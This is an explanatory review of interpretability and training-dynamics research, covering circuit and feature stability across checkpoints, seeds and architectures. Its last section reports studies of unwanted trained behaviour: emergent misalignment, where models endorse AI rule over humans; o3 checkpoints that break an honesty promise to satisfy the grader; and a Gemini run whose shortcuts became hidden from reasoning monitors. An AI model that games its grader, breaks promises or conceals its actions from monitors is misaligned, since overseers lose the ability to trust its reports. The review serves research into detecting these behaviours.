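Park then took a network trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on data that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. The fine-tuning data had 100,000 examples of one task involving Atlantis, along with some of the original data to limit forgetting. Fine-tuning on angles also made the network much better at answering other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

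Combining tasks did not solve the problem. When a network was fine-tuned on distance and a second task, it generally did worse on each test than the better of the two networks fine-tuned on a single task. Park also used a probe trained on the original cities to locate the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included the distance task, so those networks had not placed Atlantis on the existing map.

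A network trained on Atlantis from the start represented it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself was not the cause. Doubling the width, which roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, did not remove the harm from the distance task.

Park suggests that tasks whose representations differ most from those of other tasks when trained alone will interfere with adding new places. The distance task was the only clear example, so this may be specific to that task. The evidence is also correlational, because Park measured the map with probes, plots and CKA but did not alter a city's position in the activations to see whether the answers changed.

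## Whether the same components reappear across checkpoints, seeds, sizes and architectures

Park's networks all stored the positions of the cities but arranged the map differently. Circuits can also stay the same in some respects and change in others. After a network is retrained, or trained for longer, it may use the same algorithm, such as induction. It may also build that algorithm from the same kinds of component, in this case a previous-token head and an induction head, and it may even use the same individual heads, such as head 7 in layer 5. For simple tasks, the algorithm and the kinds of head usually recur, but the individual heads often change.

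### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included indirect-object identification and Greater-Than. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

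In Pythia-160M, individual heads changed function while performance stayed stable. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series (such as "12" after "11"), stopped doing this towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was beginning to do so.

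To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit for indirect-object identification in the finished model. It resembled the published GPT-2 Small circuit, except that copy-suppression heads helped the name movers to determine the output. For each step, from detecting the repeated name to choosing the answer, they calculated at many checkpoints

share = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could affect the same step)

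The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that determine the output, and they didn't change suddenly when individual heads did. This is good evidence that the algorithm lasted. But the researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing for the expected behaviour, so this shows only that heads of the right kinds still mattered. A share of 50% is also consistent with a substantial second mechanism.

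The same kinds of head also appeared in models of different sizes, at similar points in training. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. The larger models' circuits used duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

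Attention heads of the same kind can have opposite effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a token that the model is about to predict and that already appears in the text. When the model has to predict which of two names comes next, these heads suppress the correct name in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia they help because they mostly suppress the wrong name, which occurs twice in the text.

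Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learn indirect-object identification earlier, but the results from Tigges and colleagues only partly agree. In their results, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. The largest models' lower learning rates may have slowed them down. With only one run per size, some of the pattern could also be chance.

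### Induction heads that stop doing induction

Xu measured this turnover in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair AB occurs once and A then appears again at the end. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions, and a head counts as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50.

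To compare an early circuit with the final one, Xu used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = (heads in both circuits) / (heads in either circuit)

The overlap between two circuits is the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both, so a circuit with heads P and Q and one with P and R have an overlap of 1/3. Between the first checkpoint at which any head passed the selectivity threshold and the last checkpoint, the overlap was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

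The final circuits have only three or four heads, so adding or removing one head changes the overlap a lot. In OLMo, the overlap is low only because heads joined the circuit later, and none left. The evidence that heads were replaced comes from OLMoE and Pythia. The selectivity scores of OLMoE's two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia, a head that was not in the early circuit reached a score of 113.

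Xu then removed heads that had lost their induction pattern, to test whether the final models still relied on them. Three such heads in Pythia had become attention sinks, and removing them raised accuracy on the induction test by only 0.3 percentage points. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the final models scored only about 4% to 5% on this test. Removing another OLMoE head, which had been a duplicate-token head throughout, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

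A head can therefore lose the attention pattern that defines an induction head and still contribute to induction. The usual two-head circuit does not require a duplicate-token head, so OLMoE may partly rely on the position-based mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. Only OLMoE had heads that changed this way, and Xu had one training run per model, so it is unclear how common the change is.

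*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found similar turnover in the recall of facts. It traced which components contributed to answers at 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed broadly to the whole sentence stayed fairly consistent, but the set of heads specific to the answers of individual facts changed much more. Its overlap between the checkpoint at 838 billion tokens and the final model at 2.7 trillion was only about 0.2.

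Feed-forward layers changed less than attention heads, perhaps partly because Hakimi and colleagues treat each of the 32 feed-forward layers as a single component. A layer can change a lot internally and still count as the same component, which is much less likely for one of the 1,024 heads.

### Do the dates fit the batch-size formula?

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads emerge. Xu's dates look far later than the formula predicts. The table gives the prediction for each model. Pythia's context length is 2,048 tokens, and the predictions for the other models are ranges covering context lengths from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

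| Model | Tokens per update | Onset by the formula | Three heads pass Xu's threshold | Previous checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | 0.8 billion | 6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | 0.7–0.8 billion | 23 billion | 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 4.2 million | 1.1–1.3 billion | 20 billion | none |

The formula predicts when the best single head starts to improve, while Xu's dates require three heads to be strongly selective already. In Pythia, this difference and the gap between checkpoints explain the discrepancy. The selectivity of Pythia's strongest head was 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.1 billion, so the rise began about when the formula predicts. This is not an independent test, because the formula's fit included Pythia models. In a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu already found a head with a selectivity of 125.

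The other two models have no public checkpoint early enough to show the start of the rise. At least one OLMo head had passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens, and one of Xu's tables lists the crossing at 2 billion, the first checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because they thought its first checkpoint came after the transition. Xu's dates therefore don't contradict the formula, and they aren't evidence that OLMo's data or OLMoE's architecture delayed induction.

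Xu also concludes that attention sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, but counts induction heads as formed once three heads do induction, and sinks as formed only once half of all heads are sinks. In OLMo, the delay is clear whatever threshold is used. None of its heads were sinks at 23 or 52 billion tokens, 7% were at 117 billion, and 70% were at 264 billion. In OLMoE, 3.5% of heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint, where Xu first detects induction. In Pythia, both appear at the same checkpoint.

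Other properties of sinks were the same in all three models. No head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint, and heads that became sinks remained sinks. The number of sinks grew gradually in OLMoE but jumped in OLMo. Xu attributes this difference to architecture because, by Xu's account, both models trained on the same corpus, DCLM. However, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) samples OLMo 1B's training data from a different corpus, Dolma, so data may also have contributed to the difference.

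### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Features are harder than attention heads to follow through training because they have no fixed index. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that if a separate sparse autoencoder is trained for each checkpoint, the features are numbered differently in each one, and matching them afterwards is error-prone.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided the matching problem by training one autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to the earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they labelled were active in the first 1,000 updates, and over 99% were active at the end. But these percentages partly measure how similar each checkpoint is to the final one, because the autoencoder will miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint stores in a different direction.

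A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints together. Let x_c be the activation at checkpoint c for a given token. The crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths f and then reconstructs each activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Each feature i has a single strength fᵢ but a separate direction D_c,i at each checkpoint. The loss is

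L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖D_c,i‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second encourages the crosscoder to use few features at a time. If a feature's direction has length zero at a checkpoint, the crosscoder does not use the feature there.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B to study how the model learns to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same up to 286 billion.

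To find out when a feature matters, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They call this the feature's indirect effect, IE. The relative effect at checkpoint c is

|IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

where k runs over all the checkpoints. With effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These are some of the scores for Pythia-1B:

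| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that appear early in training tend to respond to particular words or word pieces, and later ones to grammatical categories. Most of the features with the largest effects were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many mattered at only one of the two. The model therefore kept changing how it did the task after its accuracy had levelled off. He and colleagues saw a similar change in a circuit during a Pythia run.

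Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. The relative effect ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both. It is also a ratio, so a feature with tiny effects can have an extreme score. It therefore makes sense to look only at features with large effects, as they did.

### When a feature only seems new

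Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this kind of crosscoder can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, and identified two causes:

- **Complete shrinkage.** The penalty on direction lengths can push a feature's direction to zero in the model where it contributes less, even though the feature is still present there.
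- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature of strength f costs f(‖D₁‖ + ‖D₂‖), and two separate ones cost f‖D₁‖ + f‖D₂‖. The totals are equal, so the penalty does nothing to favour the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed to exist only in the chat model and found the scale at which it best explained the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had labelled as chat-only were also present in the base model.

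A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch and does not penalize direction lengths worked much better. Almost none of its chat-only features showed signs of either problem.

Bayazit and colleagues' loss includes the length penalty. If the penalty shrinks a feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, the feature's estimated effect there is also zero, so the relative effect can't reveal the mistake. Some features that seem specific to one Pythia checkpoint may therefore be artefacts. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with a chat model, not checkpoints from one pretraining run, so their results don't show how many are.

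*Learning to Read Out* describes a newer crosscoder that also leaves the lengths of feature directions unconstrained, so a feature can grow or fade over training while keeping the same index. The paper applies this crosscoder to the part of the model that converts the final vector into logits. Relative changes in a feature's length over training are meaningful, but the overall scale is arbitrary.

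### What recurs across seeds

Heads of the same kind, such as Trott's previous-token heads, can be in different places in models trained from different seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* matches heads across seeds by comparing how they distribute their attention over the same text.

*What Survives the Reset* directly tests what determines where heads form by training a 144-head model three times. All three runs started with the same random weights in the layers, but had different token embeddings, data orders and tokenizers. They had no previous-token or induction heads in common. When the layers instead started with weights from a model already trained on English, the overlap between the runs' induction heads was 0.83 to 0.87, and the ones they shared were exactly the original model's induction heads.

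Models that start from the same trained weights can thus have a head in the same location, but starting with the same random weights in the layers was not enough to ensure this. Someone reusing a circuit analysis will probably find many of the same heads in another model fine-tuned from the same base, but probably not in one trained separately from scratch.

Some larger patterns do recur, such as the "fin" of spacing tokens that Wang and colleagues noticed, but the fin developed differently across their four seeds. In only two of the four did a group of tokens split off from the main cloud during training.

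Individual neurons in feed-forward layers recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart that was active on the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head.

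*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through training, also in five models. They appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss. The networks may have more in common than the low percentage of universal neurons suggests, because one network may use several neurons for what another does with one.

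Sparse autoencoders should help with this because they look for features that several neurons share, but the features they find also depend on the autoencoder's own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features recurred. If two language models seem to have different features, the autoencoders may therefore be the reason.

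Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur from one autoencoder to another carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They also reflect some real structure, because two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different features. For example, one may use directions at 0° and 90°, and another directions at 45° and 135°. Comparing the planes, or larger subspaces, would reveal similarities that a search for matching features misses.

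### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because the families usually differ in many ways. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It ranked 58 Python concepts, such as loops and imports, by how much of each concept's circuitry responds to the concept itself and not just to the keyword. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.64, and their rankings of 57 Rust concepts correlated at 0.67.

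The locations differed much more. For both programming languages, the concept-specific circuitry peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because Wilam used the same threshold in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeded 0.5. Differences in typical activation size could therefore shift the peak.

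Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, attributes a difference between families to one design choice. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Pythia uses standard attention and Qwen2.5 uses the grouped kind. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be removed, one after another, to do 80% of the possible damage to each task:

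| Model | Indirect-object identification | Induction | Recall of shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The shared facts are those that all three models in a family recall correctly. The paper's text gives eight ablations for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, but its table gives one. Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task, so its figure for that task means little.

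The counts aren't directly comparable, because removing one set of keys and values affects every query head that shares it. One ablation can disable six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only one in Pythia-1.4B. If each of the six ablations for induction in Qwen2.5-1.5B removed a different key–value head, they covered 11% of its 56 key–value heads. The 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B covered 6% of its 384 heads. By that measure, the induction circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B is no more concentrated than the one in Pythia-1.4B.

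This doesn't explain why Qwen's factual accuracy falls so far after a single ablation. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Removing one key–value head there reduced factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 7-billion one. A head this early may do basic processing that every task needs, as GPT-2's first feed-forward layer seems to. Venkatesh's control can't rule this out because it removed random heads from the middle of the network. A better control would remove other heads from the first layer and measure the damage to unrelated tasks.

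The induction results are inconclusive on this point because Venkatesh appears to have ranked heads for that test by their attention pattern, and a first-layer head that is essential for everything could easily rank below the top six.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and that isolating the effect of the attention mechanism would require matched models. The prompts differed too, as Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. The choice of facts also mattered, since Pythia-6.9B needed only 4 ablations instead of 93 when Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, though it may well concentrate some.

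### Deeper and looped models on the same data

A better-controlled comparison is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, by Kapl, Maile and colleagues. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- a standard model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters;
- the "grown" model, which reaches 36 layers by duplication, with the copies then training separately;
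- a "looped" model with 28 separate layers, eight of which it applies twice.

All three apply 36 layers to each token at the end of training, but the looped model has fewer parameters and the grown model used an estimated 26% less training compute.

Induction heads formed in the standard, grown and looped models, but the architecture influenced where they formed. In the grown model, strong induction heads had the same head index and were a multiple of four layers apart, because the growth procedure had copied them. In the looped model, induction heads in the repeated block were strong in both passes. The standard model had no such pattern.

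To test how much the models depended on these heads, Kapl and colleagues also ablated induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place, as Yin and Steinhardt had done. When they removed a large enough share of heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the standard one and became worse at predicting tokens late in a text. Function-vector heads remained more important for few-shot performance in all three models. So the architecture changed how much each kind of head contributed but didn't introduce a new kind.

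It is less clear that reusing layers is the reason. In a smaller experiment with handwritten characters, the grown and looped models learned to use the context earlier than a standard 12-layer model, but so did a standard four-layer model. The grown model started with four layers, so its advantage may come from being shallow at first.

State-space models such as Mamba are a harder case because they have no attention heads and instead carry information forward in a running state. Some other component might perform the function of an induction head, but Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Mamba concern behaviour and don't identify a mechanism. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, where researchers could check whether induction heads form. To compare all three designs fairly, they could train them on the same tokens in the same order, as Kapl and colleagues did,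 and then use activation patching, which works on any component and doesn't depend on attention patterns.

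## Unwanted behaviours under different fine-tuning and reinforcement learning setups

Developers want to know which parts of a training setup produce unwanted behaviour. Most experiments on this start from a trained model and vary the further training it receives.

### Bad advice in one field

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave broadly. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should rule over humans. The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples said they needed it for a security class. The assistant's implied intentions in the examples therefore seem to matter more than the code.

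In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on different datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Another language model rated the alignment and coherence of their answers to open-ended questions on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

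Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. Earlier fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code had made only about 6% of its answers misaligned, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. Misalignment appeared in all three model families and in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't require a large model.

Most of these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

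W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α sets its size. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment both with full fine-tuning and with a single rank-1 adapter. At rank 1, B is a single vector, so the adapter can only add a multiple of that vector to the layer's output.

This made the change easy to follow. Partway through training, the direction of B turned sharply within a short stretch of updates. The model's behaviour changed abruptly at about the same time, most clearly when the researchers scaled up the adapter at each checkpoint. The misalignment rate depends on cutoffs that could make the change look more abrupt than it was, but the direction of B is measured without them.

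In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and removed it from others. This greatly reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on different data with larger adapters. The result is good causal evidence that the models share an internal direction, but they all came from the same base model. The evidence across model families is about behaviour, and it covers many combinations of model and data with far fewer repeats of each.

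### A preference hidden in numbers

The harmful content in those datasets is easy to see, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, the training data look unrelated to the trait they pass on. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. With GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

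The trait usually did not pass between different models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed it to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, could pass it to each other.

These models differ in much more than their initial weights, so a small image classifier gives a cleaner test of the effect of those weights. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra, meaningless outputs. They then trained students only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights recognised more than half of real digits, while one that started from different weights did little better than guessing.

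Cloud and colleagues explain this with gradient descent. Suppose teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and the teacher takes a small step εd, where d = −∇L_T is the direction that most reduces its own loss L_T. Its outputs on any input change by about εJd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student trains to match those outputs under squared error with learning rate η, its first step is

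Δθ = ηε JᵀJd

and the resulting change in the teacher's loss, measured on the student, is approximately

∇L_T · Δθ = −ηε ‖Jd‖² ≤ 0

The student therefore gets closer to the teacher's trait, or at worst no further from it, whatever inputs it trains on.

In an invented example, a network has two weights, u and v. Its preference for owls is 2u + v, and its number output is u + v. In the teacher, u rises by 0.2 and v by 0.1, so its preference for owls rises by 0.5 and its number output by 0.3. Training a student only on the number output raises both of its weights by 0.15, so its preference for owls rises by 0.45. If the student's number output were v − u instead, the same training would lower u by 0.15 and raise v by 0.15, and its preference for owls would fall by 0.15.

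The proof covers one small update and gives no minimum size for the effect. In practice, student models train for many updates on sampled numbers rather than on the teacher's exact probabilities. The proof makes subliminal learning unsurprising in principle, but it can't be used to predict which traits will pass from one language model to another.

### The rank of the adapter and the wording of the prompt

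Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the adapter's rank and the system prompt, the standing instruction before each conversation, largely determine whether a trait passes between Qwen models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per dataset, varying both. The default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and one alternative identifies it as ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention a wolf after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. Without fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

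| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The effect is strongest at a middle rank, which depends on both the prompt and the trait. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for only four animals, so some of their negative results came from the choice of rank.

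Nief and colleagues ran most experiments with six seeds for generating the numbers. The choice of this seed mattered much more than the choice of fine-tuning seed. They recovered most of the effect when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network were enough to do this. Switching the adapter on everywhere except at "Qwen" nearly removed the effect.

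They then patched the outputs of those layers into a model with a different prompt and no adapter. The preference reappeared when they patched at many of the earlier positions, but not when they patched only at the last token before the answer, so attention apparently has to carry the signal forward from earlier positions.

Full fine-tuning removed the effect, so Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA. That claim is well supported for Qwen's animal preferences but too strong in general. The digit classifier used no adapters, and the gradient argument applies without them. The most consistent results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, does occur with full fine-tuning, so findings about adapters for one phenomenon don't necessarily apply to the other.

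### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, it can learn unwanted behaviour without anyone writing a harmful example. It may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

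Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
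3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did the thing in question.

With R₁ as the rate when the grader favours a behaviour and R₂ as the rate when the grader opposes it, their measure is

Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents must describe both parties' opposing preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

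They then applied it to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates of broken promises, from about 300 samples each:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
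| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

They found a similar trend for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. This probably wasn't just because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. That should also have widened the gap in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, which changed comparatively little.

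The contrasting documents provide unusually good causal evidence about behaviour because they isolate the effect of a belief about the grader. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased the effect is weaker because all the checkpoints come from a single run. In a separate comparison, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

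vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo is a different model with a different training recipe, so this doesn't refute the o3 result. It does mean that reinforcement learning of this general kind isn't enough by itself.

Nobody knows how much o3 would differ if it were trained a second time. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran reinforcement learning 60 times on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same starting weights and the same prompts in the same order. The runs produced very different personas. One model praised its own answers as deserving full marks, and others claimed to have feelings, which the original model always denied. But the model chose its own rewards, so no outside standard kept the runs alike.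 Training against a fixed grader would probably produce less variation.

Højmark and colleagues measured only behaviour, but they cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 in which linear probes showed that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is causal evidence for an internal representation, though in a different model.

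### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

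An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In one environment, the expected reward is

J = p s + (1 − p) ℓ

where p is the probability that the model reasons about its reward, s is its average score when it does, and ℓ is its average score when it relies on ordinary skill. If z is the log-odds of p, the pressure towards reward-seeking is

∂J/∂z = p (1 − p) (s − ℓ)

Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.3. The pressure towards reward-seeking is then only about 0.002. If ℓ is also parametrised by its log-odds, the pressure to improve ordinary skill is (1 − p) ℓ (1 − ℓ), or about 0.2, which is a hundred times as strong. If the two have similar learning rates, ℓ reaches s while reward-seeking is still rare, and the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

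Suppose the habit of reasoning about reward carries over to every environment but ordinary skills don't. If 10,000 updates are spread over 10 environments, each ordinary skill gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, each skill gets 10. All 10,000 updates reinforce the habit in both cases. In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking takes more environments to become dominant when it is rarer at the start.

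The conclusion depends heavily on what transfers between environments. Arithmetic and careful reading also help in many environments, and if such skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, a variety of environments gives reward-seeking no special advantage. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and reduces reward-seeking to a single number, so it does not describe internal components.

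Apollo Research and its co-authors verified their framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The o3 results fit the prediction about the variety of environments but don't test it, because they come from one run and nobody varied the number of environments. Testing whether variety was the cause would require training the same starting model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with equal compute and several seeds, and measuring Δ for each.

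### A penalty applied by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and, by mistake, applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

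How well the penalty worked depends on whether those percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken or of all attempts. If they are shares of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 89 of them mentioned in the written reasoning, there would be about 54 afterwards, 35 of them mentioned. The total would have fallen by almost half, but hidden shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 20. If they are shares of attempts, hidden shortcuts more than tripled. In either case, someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

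This is one run, and because the change was an accident, nobody planned matched repeats. The figures describe what the model wrote and did, so they don't identify an internal component. But they moved in the direction one would expect when training penalises admitting an act as well as the act itself, and Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

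Models can also leave out their motives when there is no such penalty. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%, so they took at least some of those actions without writing about the grader.
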